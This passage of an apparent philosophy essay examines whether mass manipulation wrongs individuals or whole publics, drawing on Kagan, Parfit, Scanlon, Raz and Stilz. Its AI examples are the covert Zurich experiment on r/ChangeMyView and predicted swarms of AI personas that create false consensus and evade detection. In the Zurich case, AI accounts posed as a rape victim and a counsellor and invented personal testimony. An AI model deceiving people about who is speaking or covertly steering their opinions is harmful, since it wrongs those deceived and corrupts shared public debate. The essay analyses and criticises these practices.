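The arithmetic also provides no objection to manipulation for a good cause. Nobody in Kagan's example thinks the chickens' suffering is a benefit, but most political manipulators believe their side deserves to win, and some of them are right. In Parfit's example, the multiplication that gives a citizen a reason to vote for the better candidate, Superior, gives her a much stronger reason to trick 10,000 other people into doing so. Anyone who thinks tricking them would still be wrong needs an objection that doesn't depend on who wins.

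Kagan has a separate argument about the torturers, because there seems to be no trigger if the victim can't feel any single switch make his pain worse. Kagan denies that such cases are possible. If no switch made a difference to how the victim feels, then his answer would never change when he was asked after each switch whether he was in pain. He said "no" at the start, so he would still say "no" after a thousand switches. But by then he is in agony, so some switch must have made a difference.

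Nefsky, who calls the general difficulty the Problem of Collective Harm, published a reply in 2011. She considers a village that overfishes its lake and suggests that there may be no sharp boundary between a stock that can replenish itself and one that can't (discussed in Philosophy, et cetera, 2013). If no particular fish triggers the collapse, then no angler has a small chance of having caught that fish, so there is no chance to multiply by the size of the harm. Chappell answers that the harm may instead come in degrees, with each fish caught leaving the stock a little weaker. Mattias Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky finds serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but does not show that his conclusion is false.

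This dispute hardly matters for votes, because a vote count has a sharp threshold. It matters for trust and the quality of debate, because no single message leaves a town unable to discuss its water supply sensibly. Chappell's graded harms fit these losses better than triggers do. They are also easier to accept here than in the torture case, because Kagan objects to imperceptible pain but allows that parts of well-being beyond experience might come in imperceptible amounts. For example, a resident can understand her city slightly less well than last year without feeling any different.

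### Ten thousand changed votes

At the corrected rate of one in a thousand, Christiano's shopping example gives 10,000 changed choices among 10 million people. He adds that democratic theory needs to track such effects. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Florida cast about 5.7 percent of the national vote, so if 10,000 people nationwide had changed their minds, with no state targeted, about 565 of them would have been in Florida. If they had all switched from Bush to Al Gore, Gore would have won the state by roughly 600 votes. If they had instead been Gore supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, he would have won by about 30.

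Field figures for AI campaign texts put the effect at about 160 changed votes per million people reached. At that rate, 1,600 votes would have changed nationally and about 90 in Florida, too few to reverse the result. A sender who knew Florida would be close could have reversed the result by reaching 1.7 million people there.

The example also shows that it matters a great deal whether there is one sender. If one company had turned those 565 Bush voters, it would have decided the presidency. If 565 people had each tricked one neighbour, no one person would have decided it, because Gore would still have won without any one of the tricks. Kagan could object only that each person ran a tiny risk of being decisive, and Parfit only that each belonged to a group that together decided the election.

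### Whose complaint is large enough

Contractualists, of whom T. M. Scanlon is the best known, reject adding up small effects on different people. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and each objection must rest on what the principle does to an individual, so a million slight complaints do not combine into a serious one. In Christiano's example, 9,990,000 people received a message that had no effect on them. The other 10,000 changed their votes, but Benn and Lazar point out that a person's own vote almost certainly makes no difference to how things turn out for her. On Scanlon's view, then, nobody seems to have much to complain about.

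Benn and Lazar largely accept this. They use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to change any particular person but has a real effect on the group, and they argue that it does not gravely wrong individuals. In their view, a failed attempt at manipulation is not much less serious than a successful one made at the same odds. If a successful long-shot manipulation were as serious as a successful one that was almost sure to work, then everyone who ignored a long-shot message would have nearly as serious a complaint as someone who was successfully manipulated by near-certain means. Since that is implausible, they conclude that low odds make even a successful manipulation less serious. They worry instead that a few people acquire the power to move whole populations.

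The step about failed attempts looks weak because, under the same account, poor odds of success reduce only the disrespect in manipulation and not the damage to the victim's will. Someone who ignores the message doesn't suffer that damage. If the damage matters much, success is far worse than failure and the argument fails. The odds are also poor only for each recipient. A sender who reaches 10 million people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being manipulated, can be practically certain of manipulating about 10,000. Parfit makes a similar point about nuclear engineers. If they ignored every one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, and many reactors each had many parts that carried such a risk every day, there would be a catastrophe fairly soon.

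It also doesn't matter much that the 10,000 could never find out who they are. Parfit notes that radiation may cause a cancer many years later, and that the victim is seriously harmed even if no one knows the cause.

People who were never manipulated may have a larger complaint, because an election has a single result that applies to everyone. If the wrong side wins Florida because of manipulation, each citizen lives under the whole of the resulting government, and someone who loses her health insurance under it has lost something substantial. A contractualist can take her loss seriously without adding it to anyone else's. But if the same government had won fairly, she would have lost the same insurance and had no complaint of this kind. Her objection must therefore be that someone manipulated the decision, which requires a claim to a fairly made decision. Christiano thinks that each citizen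 has such a claim, but whether it belongs to her or to the people as a body is disputed. The complaint also arises only if the manipulation changed the result.

Another answer is to judge the practice of sending such messages rather than each message separately. A contractualist can ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that lets campaigns do this whenever they like, much as one might judge a rule that governs all of an AI assistant's conversations. Each person's risk is larger when all the messages are counted. If a person received a thousand messages in a year, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing her mind, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because the chances are not independent. Benn and Lazar warn that seeing an advertisement repeatedly isn't like rolling a die repeatedly, and someone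 who resists one misleading appeal may resist most of them. Still, a sizeable risk each year of adopting someone else's aims is more than a trivial burden, and it falls mainly on people with little time to check what they read.

On another view, the attempt itself is the wrong, whether or not it works. All 10 million recipients then have a complaint, and we don't need to know how effective the manipulation was. But each complaint is slight, and if contractualists may not add them up, manipulating 10 million people would be no worse than manipulating ten. A better version treats the campaign as one attempt. The sender had a single plan to win an election by exploiting whoever turned out to be exploitable, not 10 million separate plans that would each probably fail. The scale of that goal is part of the plan. This version applies to failed campaigns as well as successful ones, and it doesn't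 excuse the manipulator in the safe seat if he expected a close race. It explains less when two hundred groups each have a modest plan.

### Reminding one side to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with a button for reporting that they had voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. One control group of about 600,000 people saw the reminder without the pictures, and another of about the same size saw no reminder. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues matched about six million users to public voting records and published the results in *Nature* in 2012. The reminder without pictures had no detectable effect on turnout. The researchers estimated that the version with pictures sent about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 indirectly, through friends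 who had seen it.

The direct effect is about one voter for every thousand people who saw the message, the same rate as in Christiano's corrected example. Few people would say that the reminder wrongfully manipulated voters. Some may have voted only because their friends had, which is a poor reason. But Christiano's condition also requires a conflict of purpose, and most of these people presumably had nothing against voting. The reminder also favoured no party. One can still object that Facebook experimented on its users without asking them.

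In a 2014 essay, *Engineering an Election*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, preferred one candidate in a close race and had the company's voting reminder shown only to users whose data suggested that they agreed with him. Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering, meaning that an intermediary selects what people see to suit its own agenda rather than theirs. At the 2010 rate, about 540,000 reminders to Gore supporters in Florida would have produced enough extra votes to overcome Bush's margin there in 2000, even without the effect on friends.

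Digital gerrymandering makes the contractualist's difficulty worse. The people who get the reminder receive accurate and probably welcome information, and Facebook does not owe the others a reminder. Zuckerberg would tilt the election without changing anybody's opinion. If he acts wrongly, the wrong is in selecting who gets the reminder, which nobody could discover by looking at any one person's screen. Parfit's idea of judging a set of acts handles the case easily, because one agent chooses the whole set for its combined effect.

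Christiano's paper contains material for an objection that he does not make himself. Campaign workers have always used what they learn on the doorstep to decide whom to remind on polling day, and they don't go back to their opponents' voters. Hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the people they skip. But a party's canvassers are openly partisan, and the other party can send out its own. Christiano holds that political persuasion becomes manipulative when the persuader does not acknowledge that his interests may conflict with his audience's, and a platform that seems to treat its users alike would be concealing that possible conflict. If Facebook announced the plan in advance, the other side could at least organise its own reminders, though it would have no comparable network for sending them.

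## Whether a people can be wronged as a collective

Zittrain's selective voting reminder gives nobody false information, so anyone who thinks Facebook would wrong somebody by sending it has to look beyond the individual recipients for a victim. On the collective reading of the water company case, the victim is the city. That reading can be correct only if a public can hold a right that doesn't break down into its members' rights, and manipulation breaches that right.

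In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, the political theorist Peter Jones warns against confusing group rights with rights that people have because they belong to a group. A student may use the university library only because she belongs to the university, but the right is hers. The right to vote is also individual, so a firm that destroyed one resident's ballot would infringe that resident's right. The usual example of a group right is a people's right to govern itself, which no citizen could exercise alone.

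### Rights that members hold together

Jones distinguishes two ideas of a group right. A collective right belongs to a set of individuals who hold it jointly, so it is "their" right. A corporate right belongs to the group as a single entity with its own moral standing, so it is "its" right. "Joint" is a clearer word for the first kind here, because either kind would support the collective reading.

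The most influential account of joint rights is Joseph Raz's, from 1986. He holds that someone has a right when one of their interests is important enough to put others under a duty. A group has a joint right when its members' interests in a public good together justify such a duty, although no single member's interest would. Jones illustrates this with a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. The safety of all the pedestrians may oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, even though one pedestrian's safety would not. Pedestrians have no officers, membership list or way of making decisions together, so on this account an unorganised public can hold a right.

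In the water referendum, the public good would be a result that reflects what the voters think. One resident's interest in such a result may be too slight to justify limits on what campaigners can send, but the interests of 300,000 residents may justify them. If they do, the firm would have breached a duty it owed to the residents as a group.

Christiano would presumably reject the step about the single resident, since he thinks each citizen has a right to take part as an equal. The legal theorist Denise Réaume gives an example that supports him. Clean air is a public good, yet an industrialist who fouls it seems to wrong each person who has to breathe it. She contrasts clean air with what she calls participatory goods, such as a friendship or a team game, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. She argues that only groups can have rights to participatory goods. Public debate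 looks more like one of these, because nobody can debate alone.

Jones defends a similar conclusion by imagining that only one man had a right that his nation govern itself. His compatriots would be self-governing because he was entitled to it, and he would have a claim over their lives that they lacked. This is a good argument against giving the right to one person, but Christiano gives it to everybody. He and Raz still differ on how much one resident may demand. A resident with a full claim of her own can insist on a new referendum even if nobody else cares, but she can't if the right is joint.

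Raz's account also depends on adding up interests, and he accepts that a group's size affects the weight of its right. Contractualists such as Scanlon can hardly accept that. They might find corporate rights easier to accept, since a group that is a single claimant has a single complaint, with no need to add up its members' interests.

### Groups as agents

A group must be more than a crowd to be a single claimant. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents because they form beliefs and aims, act on them and keep them reasonably consistent. Their best-known argument is that a group's view can differ from the views of its members. Suppose three city councillors agree to recommend selling the water company only if it is losing money and a private owner would run it better. One councillor believes both conditions are met, another believes only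 the first is, and the third believes only the second is. If the council adopts the majority view on each condition, it will recommend the sale, even though two of its three members think the conditions for selling have not been met.

| | Is it losing money? | Would a private owner do better? | Recommend the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
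| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the rule. To be consistent, the council has to adopt an answer that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that such a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes but can't be reduced to them. Agency isn't enough for rights, since a robot could be an agent. But in their view, a group that can also take on obligations and be held to them is a person of a limited kind and has some rights.

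A city government passes this test. It owns property, signs contracts and can be sued. The voters on polling day probably don't, because they answer one question and nobody reconciles it with their other answers, so they can vote for lower taxes in March and more spending in June. Still, a referendum is one of the ways the city as an organisation makes decisions, so the firm corrupted the city's decision. Someone who falsifies the accounts given to a company's board wrongs the company in much the same way, even if he misleads each director only slightly.

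This version of the claim has trouble with governments that manipulate their own citizens, a central worry in a democracy. If the city government had sent the messages itself, to get rid of an expensive company, the victim and the culprit would be the same corporate body, and the people with the obvious grievance would be the residents. Raz's joint right easily covers such cases. Jones notes a related difficulty, which is that once we separate a group from its members, the right may really belong to an institution. This is presumably why people don't describe the rights of Parliament as group rights.

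List and the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi apply the idea of group agency to peoples in *Can There Be a Global Demos?* (2010). They require only that a collection of people could be organised democratically into a state-like agent, so some publics that have no institutions yet would qualify. The paper concerns global democracy, however, and the claim that a merely potential agent can be wronged is a further step. If it can, the worst manipulation would be the kind that leaves people too suspicious of one another to organise, whether or not it swings a vote.

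### A shared political will

The political theorist Anna Stilz takes a position between these two in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). She doubts that voting by itself makes anyone self-governing, because each voter has a negligible share of control and may be outvoted on everything. In her view, people govern themselves when they share a commitment to a common political enterprise and to certain ways of running it, when they formed that commitment under conditions that allow free deliberation, and when their institutions reflect it.

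Stilz gives the small-scale example of a university department that chooses its own new colleagues. She often disagrees with the department's choices, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled one, even to impose the candidate she had wanted. Her complaint would be that he had taken away a decision that she and her colleagues were entitled to make together.

Stilz writes about political boundaries, not manipulation, but her account extends to it fairly naturally. If the city's residents are committed to settling such questions by an honest vote, the firm overrode them as the dean did, but covertly. One rigged referendum would leave most of their shared commitments intact, but a campaign that used lies to turn residents against deciding things together would do more damage, because it would corrupt the commitments themselves. Her account also explains what a government does wrong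 when it manipulates its own citizens, since it can then no longer claim to reflect a will they formed freely.

Stilz's account makes it harder than Raz's does to say that an unorganised public can be wronged as a collective. She thinks a people exists only when its members cooperate through institutions and have come to value doing so. This condition allows a city or a nation to count as a people but excludes the worldwide audience of a video platform.

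### Objections to the demos as a victim

One objection is that no demos exists until procedures create it, so a manipulator has nobody to wrong. Stilz accepts that institutions create peoples, but a city that has governed itself for generations is already a people when the referendum starts. The objection has more force when the vote is about who the people are. Stilz imagines that the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany after 1945, based on a referendum in which American voters outnumbered German ones. She argues that the annexation would not have been legitimate, because a majority vote can't settle whether the right group is voting. It would be odd to say that someone who manipulated that referendum had wronged the combined electorate, since it had no claim to decide the matter.

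Membership is also contested. The opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) compares three principles for deciding who should vote together: people who live near one another, everyone a decision affects, or everyone whom the laws bind. All three would pick out the same people in an isolated country, like Japan before American warships arrived in the 1850s, but not in a connected world. Commuters who drink the city's water but vote elsewhere, for instance, are affected by the sale. Stilz denies that being affected is enough, borrowing Robert Nozick's example of a woman whose four suitors don't get a vote on whom she marries. We can say that the firm wronged the city without settling the commuters' case, because the long-standing residents belong to it on any of these principles. The dispute affects who can share in the complaint and in any remedy.

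Membership also changes as people move, die and come of age. A corporate body survives this, as a football club survives the loss of its players. If the right is joint, a change of members strictly means a new right-holder, though Jones thinks this matters little in practice as long as the members' interests stay much the same. The joint view is flexible, but, as *Group rights and shared interests* points out, it treats stamp collectors and whole populations alike, as individuals united only by a shared interest. On this view, whatever is special about a people governing itself has to come from the importance of that interest.

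Some sceptics say that a group can't be wronged because it feels nothing. This counts against corporate rights only if a right-holder must have feelings, and it doesn't apply to joint rights, which people hold together. Someone can also be wronged without any bad experience, as in Benn and Lazar's haircut case. A deeper worry is that only individual lives matter in the end. List and Pettit agree and conclude that groups should have only those rights that benefit individuals. A city's right to an honest referendum could pass that test fairly easily.

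The hardest objection is that many people may be glad of the result. Nearly half of the voters in the water referendum wanted the sale before the firm sent anything. If the city's complaint were about losing the company, it would be odd to make it on their behalf. But Stilz's department example shows that someone who got the outcome she wanted can still share the grievance, because she too was committed to the procedure. This reply doesn't apply to residents who never valued deciding things with the rest of the city. Stilz thinks it is sometimes permissible to bind such dissenters to common institutions, but that doesn't make them part of the shared will, so their complaint against the firm would have to be individual.

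### Complaining, consenting and forgiving

If manipulation wrongs people only as individuals, each recipient can waive her own complaint. A resident who volunteered to receive deceptive messages, perhaps as part of a study, would have no complaint about them. But if the residents also hold a right together, her consent doesn't waive it for the others, who have to live with the result of her vote. Only the city could permit covert campaigning, through a procedure its members accept.

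If only the city can forgive the firm, it may do so without the consent of those who lost most. After the sale, a majority that likes the new owner might vote to forgive the firm. Jones notes the worry that if a group has standing on some question, its members will have none. That need not follow, because the city's right to an honest vote can exist alongside each recipient's right not to be lied to. A majority could then waive the city's complaint but not the recipients'. Whether anyone could sue over either complaint is a separate legal question.

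The accounts also differ about a campaign that influences nobody. The corporate view handles this case best, because an attempt to defraud a company wrongs the company even if the board sees through it. Stilz could likewise say that a dean who tries to overrule the department and fails still wrongs it. On Raz's account the public good is undamaged, so the residents can complain only that the firm put it at risk. That complaint weakens as the chance of success falls, and the response rates for campaign texts suggest that the chance is often low.

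### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

In 2025 a much smaller public faced these questions, the members of r/ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments in reply, by The Decoder's count.

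*How Far Did They Go?*, by Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed, describes the experiment's design. Some comments were generic. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each comment, the software drafted sixteen replies, another model ranked them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

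The AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed examined an archive of 1,532 comments and found that the accounts claimed an identity in the first person in 43 percent of them and appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have, in 65 percent. The researchers who ran the accounts defended their choice of forum by saying that its users ask for arguments against their own views, but users who ask for arguments haven't thereby agreed to receive invented testimony.

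The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said it had no power to block publication. It said that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their value.

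The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers had approval to use arguments based on values but never sought approval to switch to personalised replies.

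An unpublished draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The Pursuit article criticises the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or how the forum gives out rewards. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, so the disputed figure never went through peer review. They also permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported.

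The moderators thought the forum itself had been wronged. "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals," they wrote, as quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment On Reddit*. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' freedom to study technology, also listed the community separately from the manipulated people among those wronged, in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

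Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, gave the most concrete account of the damage. She asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. This is damage to a shared good, and any regular user could complain of it, including one who never read an AI comment. It is harder to blame the researchers entirely for this damage. The forum may well have had other bots already, in which case some of the trust was misplaced, and the news of the experiment, rather than the experiment itself, reduced it. But the news was true because of what the researchers did, and keeping quiet would only have left users with trust that was no longer warranted.

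The rule against AI comments gives better grounds for a grievance that belongs to the community. If every user who came across the comments had privately agreed to take part, but nobody had asked the moderators, the researchers would have deceived none of these users but would still have broken a rule that no single user had the authority to waive. If instead the moderators had agreed and the users knew nothing, the forum would have much less to complain about, but the man who confided in a fictitious rape survivor would have as much as before. Since either complaint can exist without the other, the forum's complaint is not just the sum of its members' complaints. The researchers' first apology was for breaking the community's rules.

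The forum's users, taken together, have an interest in keeping the rules their discussions depend on. A joint right of Raz's kind explains the whole grievance, so we needn't conclude that the forum has moral standing of its own. The moderators' role makes the forum look more like one of List and Pettit's agents than an electorate does, since they enforce rules, file complaints and have agreed to other studies. But users don't elect them, and some commenters thought the research was worth the deception, so it is unclear how far the moderators spoke for everybody.

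The moderators objected to covert manipulation without permission, so they could have made almost the same complaint even if the AI accounts had earned no deltas for changing users' views. In its first reply, the university weighed the risk of trauma, which only individuals can suffer. It later came closer to the moderators' view, stating that its ethics committee now intends to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

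A national electorate has no equivalent of moderators, who can refuse an experiment from a fairly neutral position. A government that consented on its citizens' behalf to covert campaigning would usually have a stake in the result. If an electorate's permission is needed, the citizens themselves would have to give it, in a vote that nobody had manipulated.

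## What public deliberation needs and how mass manipulation damages it

The moderators of the forum r/ChangeMyView could point to the written rule that the Zurich researchers broke. A country's political debate has no such rules, so anyone who claims that manipulation has damaged it must first say what a healthy debate requires. Deliberative democrats give the most detailed answers. They hold that a political decision gets its legitimacy from the public discussion behind it as well as from the vote.

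### What deliberative democrats require

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work underlies much of this theory, describes a public sphere of conversations, associations and media in which citizens discuss common problems. In his view, people who argue in earnest already assume that anyone may join in, that speakers mean what they say, and that only the better argument should carry weight. Opinion formed this way should influence parliaments and courts, which make the binding decisions.

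Joshua Cohen turned a similar ideal into a definition of democracy. Fabienne Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes his definition, in which citizens justify the terms of their association "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Cohen means that they should have equal chances to influence the outcome, not only an equal legal right to speak, so power outside the debate matters too. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) explains that firms that can move their investments elsewhere at little cost are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoned discussion about labour standards. A campaign that can win with covert messages can likewise leave the argument whenever it is losing.

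No real conversation meets these standards, and much of politics consists of slogans, protests and advertisements. Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors responded with the idea of a deliberative system, which David Owen and Smith describe as the latest phase of the theory. They judge the whole system by whether it informs citizens' preferences, encourages mutual respect and includes many voices. An angry march may do none of this itself and still help by forcing newspapers to cover an issue they had ignored. Similarly, one dishonest leaflet does little damage if the rest of the system exposes it.

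Chambers warned in 2009 that theorists were abandoning the mass public for small, well-run forums. She distinguished rhetoric that makes an audience think from rhetoric meant mainly to win its support. Peter Stone adds that including everyone is not enough, because some criticisms of small forums make sense only if the people are also supposed to be in control. If everyone could speak but one firm decided what they believed, the public would be included but would not govern itself.

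Together, these writers want four things from public debate. People who disagree with a claim must be able to challenge it. Citizens need roughly equal chances to influence one another. Speakers should be sincere, which includes being who they appear to be. Citizens also need a fairly accurate idea of what others think, because nobody can justify a policy to people whose views they misunderstand. The theory mostly takes this last condition for granted.

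### Invented consensus

Manipulation can give people false beliefs about each other as well as about the issue. In the *Science* policy paper *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe how one operator could run thousands of AI personas in online communities. The personas could stay for months, testing different messages on users and varying their style and posting times to avoid detection. The researchers expect the most immediate effect to be a synthetic consensus, a false appearance of agreement that can shift opinions because people adjust their views to what their peers seem to believe.

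This can mislead even someone who reasons well. A resident in the water referendum has no idea whether a private owner would run the company better, so she starts at 50 percent. She assumes that any neighbour who has looked into it will be right 60 percent of the time. Ten accounts tell her, apparently independently, that the sale is a good idea. Each one multiplies the odds by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), so together they should make her about 98 percent sure. But if all ten accounts belong to the firm, which would have praised the sale whatever the facts, she has learned nothing and should still be at 50 percent. Her only mistake is about how many people were speaking, and she has no practical way to discover it.

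The loss of independent judgement can also make a group's decisions less reliable. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that when voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Suppose a swarm persuades 30 of them to back the wrong answer. The majority is then right only if at least 51 of the other 71 vote correctly, and the chance of that is about 3 percent.

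In a large electorate, whether manipulation changes the result depends on how accurate voters were beforehand. At 60 percent accuracy, a swarm would have to capture one voter in six to turn a right majority into a wrong one, and at 51 percent only one in fifty. Both figures apply only to questions that have a right answer. Kalla's covert chatbot moved about one person in a hundred, and campaign texts moved far fewer, so on present evidence a swarm would succeed only where opinion was already almost evenly divided.

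Schroeder and colleagues concede that earlier operations achieved little. One percent of Twitter's users saw 70 percent of the posts from Russia's 2016 operation, and researchers could measure no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame human labour and clumsy messages, and predict that language models will remove both limits. They seem right about the messages. It is less clear that swarms can also get people's attention, though a persona that spends a year in a gardening group has a better chance than a stranger's text message.

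A swarm might also do damage without changing anyone's mind about the issue. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe research finding that partisans overestimate how extreme the other side is and fear that it will abuse democratic rules, which gives them a reason to abandon the rules first. Correcting the mistake increased support for democratic norms. False information about other citizens could presumably reduce that support, but this is an inference, and nobody has shown a swarm doing it. The people harmed would include those who never saw a fake post but whose neighbours now wrongly think them extreme or undemocratic. They could complain only on the shared-good reading, or as part of a collective.

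### Messages that nobody else sees

When a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can say so in front of the same public. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that conversations with an AI have no such common forum. Neither did the water firm's messages. Parents read about sick children, pensioners read about their bills, and nobody outside the firm saw both. Opponents of the sale would have asked for the test results if they had known about the claims. An experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests how much this matters. A later correction reversed a rise in conspiracy beliefs, but critics are unlikely to correct a message they never see.

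Private persuasion is older than the internet, and deliberative democrats count conversations in pubs and at kitchen tables as part of public debate without expecting anyone to record them. People in those conversations can answer back and repeat what they heard to others, who may disagree. The 200,000 messages, by contrast, have one author, who alone can see them all. A public archive of every version would restore much of what is lost. It would work less well for a chatbot that composes a new argument for each person, since critics would face thousands of different transcripts.

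Most recipients will also meet opposing views elsewhere. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves say that fears about filter bubbles were overstated, and that people sort themselves by politics less online than in their face-to-face networks. So private messages do the most damage when they arrive just before a vote, or concern something too obscure for others to be discussing.

### Employers and Employees

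Christiano is mainly concerned with equality. He uses a two-group model to explain how ordinary working life could divide citizens into manipulators and the people they manipulate.

The model begins with the economist Anthony Downs's idea that people gather information until finding more would take more effort than it is worth. But people can't judge the worth of information they don't have, so they have to begin with what Christiano calls free information, which they picked up for some other reason, at school, from friends or at work.

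Imagine two groups who mix mostly among themselves. The first group, employers, includes business owners, lawyers and other professionals whose work depends on law and politics. They learn about both to do their jobs, earn bonuses when things go well, and pick up more in casual conversation with one another. The second group, employees, does simple work under orders for a steady wage, with no union and no say in how the firm is run. They learn little about politics from their work or from their friends, who have similar jobs. They get their political information from whatever catches their attention on television and social media.

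The gap then widens, because someone who already knows a fair amount can see what she is missing and has the skills to find it, while someone who knows little has less reason to suspect that anything is missing. Christiano argues that Employees know less about how the political system affects their interests, not that they are less intelligent or can't tell when those interests are suffering. Knowing less makes it harder for them to distinguish a good argument from a message that only frightens them or confirms what they already think.

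Christiano also has to explain who sends the messages. Campaigns, media companies and targeting algorithms are expensive, and he cites research that most American campaign money comes from the top tenth of the income distribution. Richer people tend to want less redistribution than poorer people. The people who can afford to send messages are therefore also the best able to see through them, and their aims conflict with those of many recipients. Once some of the rich exploit this, the case meets his definition of objective manipulation.

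Christiano calls his argument extremely speculative. The best evidence for it is on the link between work and knowledge. Studies find that union members know more about economic and workplace issues than non-members in the same jobs. The claim that ignorance makes people easy to manipulate has less support. John Zaller's 1992 work on American public opinion suggests that the least attentive citizens are often hard to persuade because political messages don't reach them, and that people who pay moderate attention can be the easiest to persuade. Field results for AI campaign texts are consistent with this, since most recipients never reply. Christiano's argument fits better where the message reaches everyone, as in a shared feed or an assistant that people already use.

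The proposed remedies include better schools in poor areas, public money for associations that speak for working people, and rules requiring platforms to show users a range of opinion. The most ambitious is a right for workers to share in running their workplaces, through democratic unions or in the firm itself. Christiano thinks an employee has a complaint about her conditions even before anyone sends her a message, because she can't know what she is missing.

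But Peter argues that deliberative democrats face a dilemma whenever they make political equality a condition of legitimacy. A demanding requirement would settle large questions, such as who controls firms, before citizens had discussed them. A less demanding one would leave those questions open but let the discussion go ahead among people who can't take part on equal terms.

### Doubting real people

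Fakes can also affect people who don't believe them. Schroeder and colleagues expect that as users realise how much online speech may be machine-generated, they will trust all of it less, accuse real people of being bots, and retreat into private groups or silence. Attention would then concentrate on celebrities and big brands. Some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign spreads confusion. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron describe a related benefit, the "liar's dividend", which a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

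Most of this is prediction. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Orchinik and Rand, who found that a short warning halved the effect of AI persuasion on political attitudes. If the warning worked partly by making people discount good arguments, a public that constantly hears about fakes will be harder to inform as well as harder to manipulate.

Honest speakers have an especially clear complaint. Suppose a resident posts a true account of brown water coming out of her tap, and her neighbours, who have heard about the firm's fake messages, assume her post is fake too. She has lost the hearing that a sincere speaker can normally expect, yet the individual reading of the wrong does not count her as wronged, because the firm neither deceived nor targeted her. The neighbours share the blame if they dismissed her carelessly, but the firm gave them good reason to be suspicious.

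### Officials and the synthetic public

Habermas wants public opinion to influence the institutions that make decisions, so it matters whose opinion reaches them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a failure that involves no fraud, in which an agency asks for comments on a proposed rule and verifies every sender's identity. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the sender cared enough to spend time on it. Once most people use AI to write their letters, such a letter no longer shows this, and the agency misjudges how strongly the public feels.

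Fraud makes it even harder for a government to learn what the public wants. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017, when it proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them, and a college student had sent millions more on the other side. The fake comments may not have changed the decision, because the commission's chairman had announced his plan before the comments arrived, but they made the process useless as a guide to what Americans wanted. This happened before modern language models existed.

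Defences against manipulation also have drawbacks. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect flooded agencies to adopt complicated forms or paid priority channels, which shut out people with little time or money. Christiano's Employees would be among them.

Feofanov (2026), in *The Synthetic Public*, gives a name to the appearance of mass support that bot networks, AI and click farms produce. The article offers little evidence, and its claim that such influence can become near-total is hard to reconcile with the field results. Feofanov also claims that audiences keep their opinions however good the arguments against them, which would limit manipulators too. More usefully, he argues that simulated voters, language models that answer survey questions as members of a demographic group would, can't count as a legitimate expression of voters' will. This would be true even if the simulation were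 perfect. If a council asked one whether to sell the water company, it might get the answer a referendum would have given, but the residents would not have made the decision.

### If voters rarely deliberate

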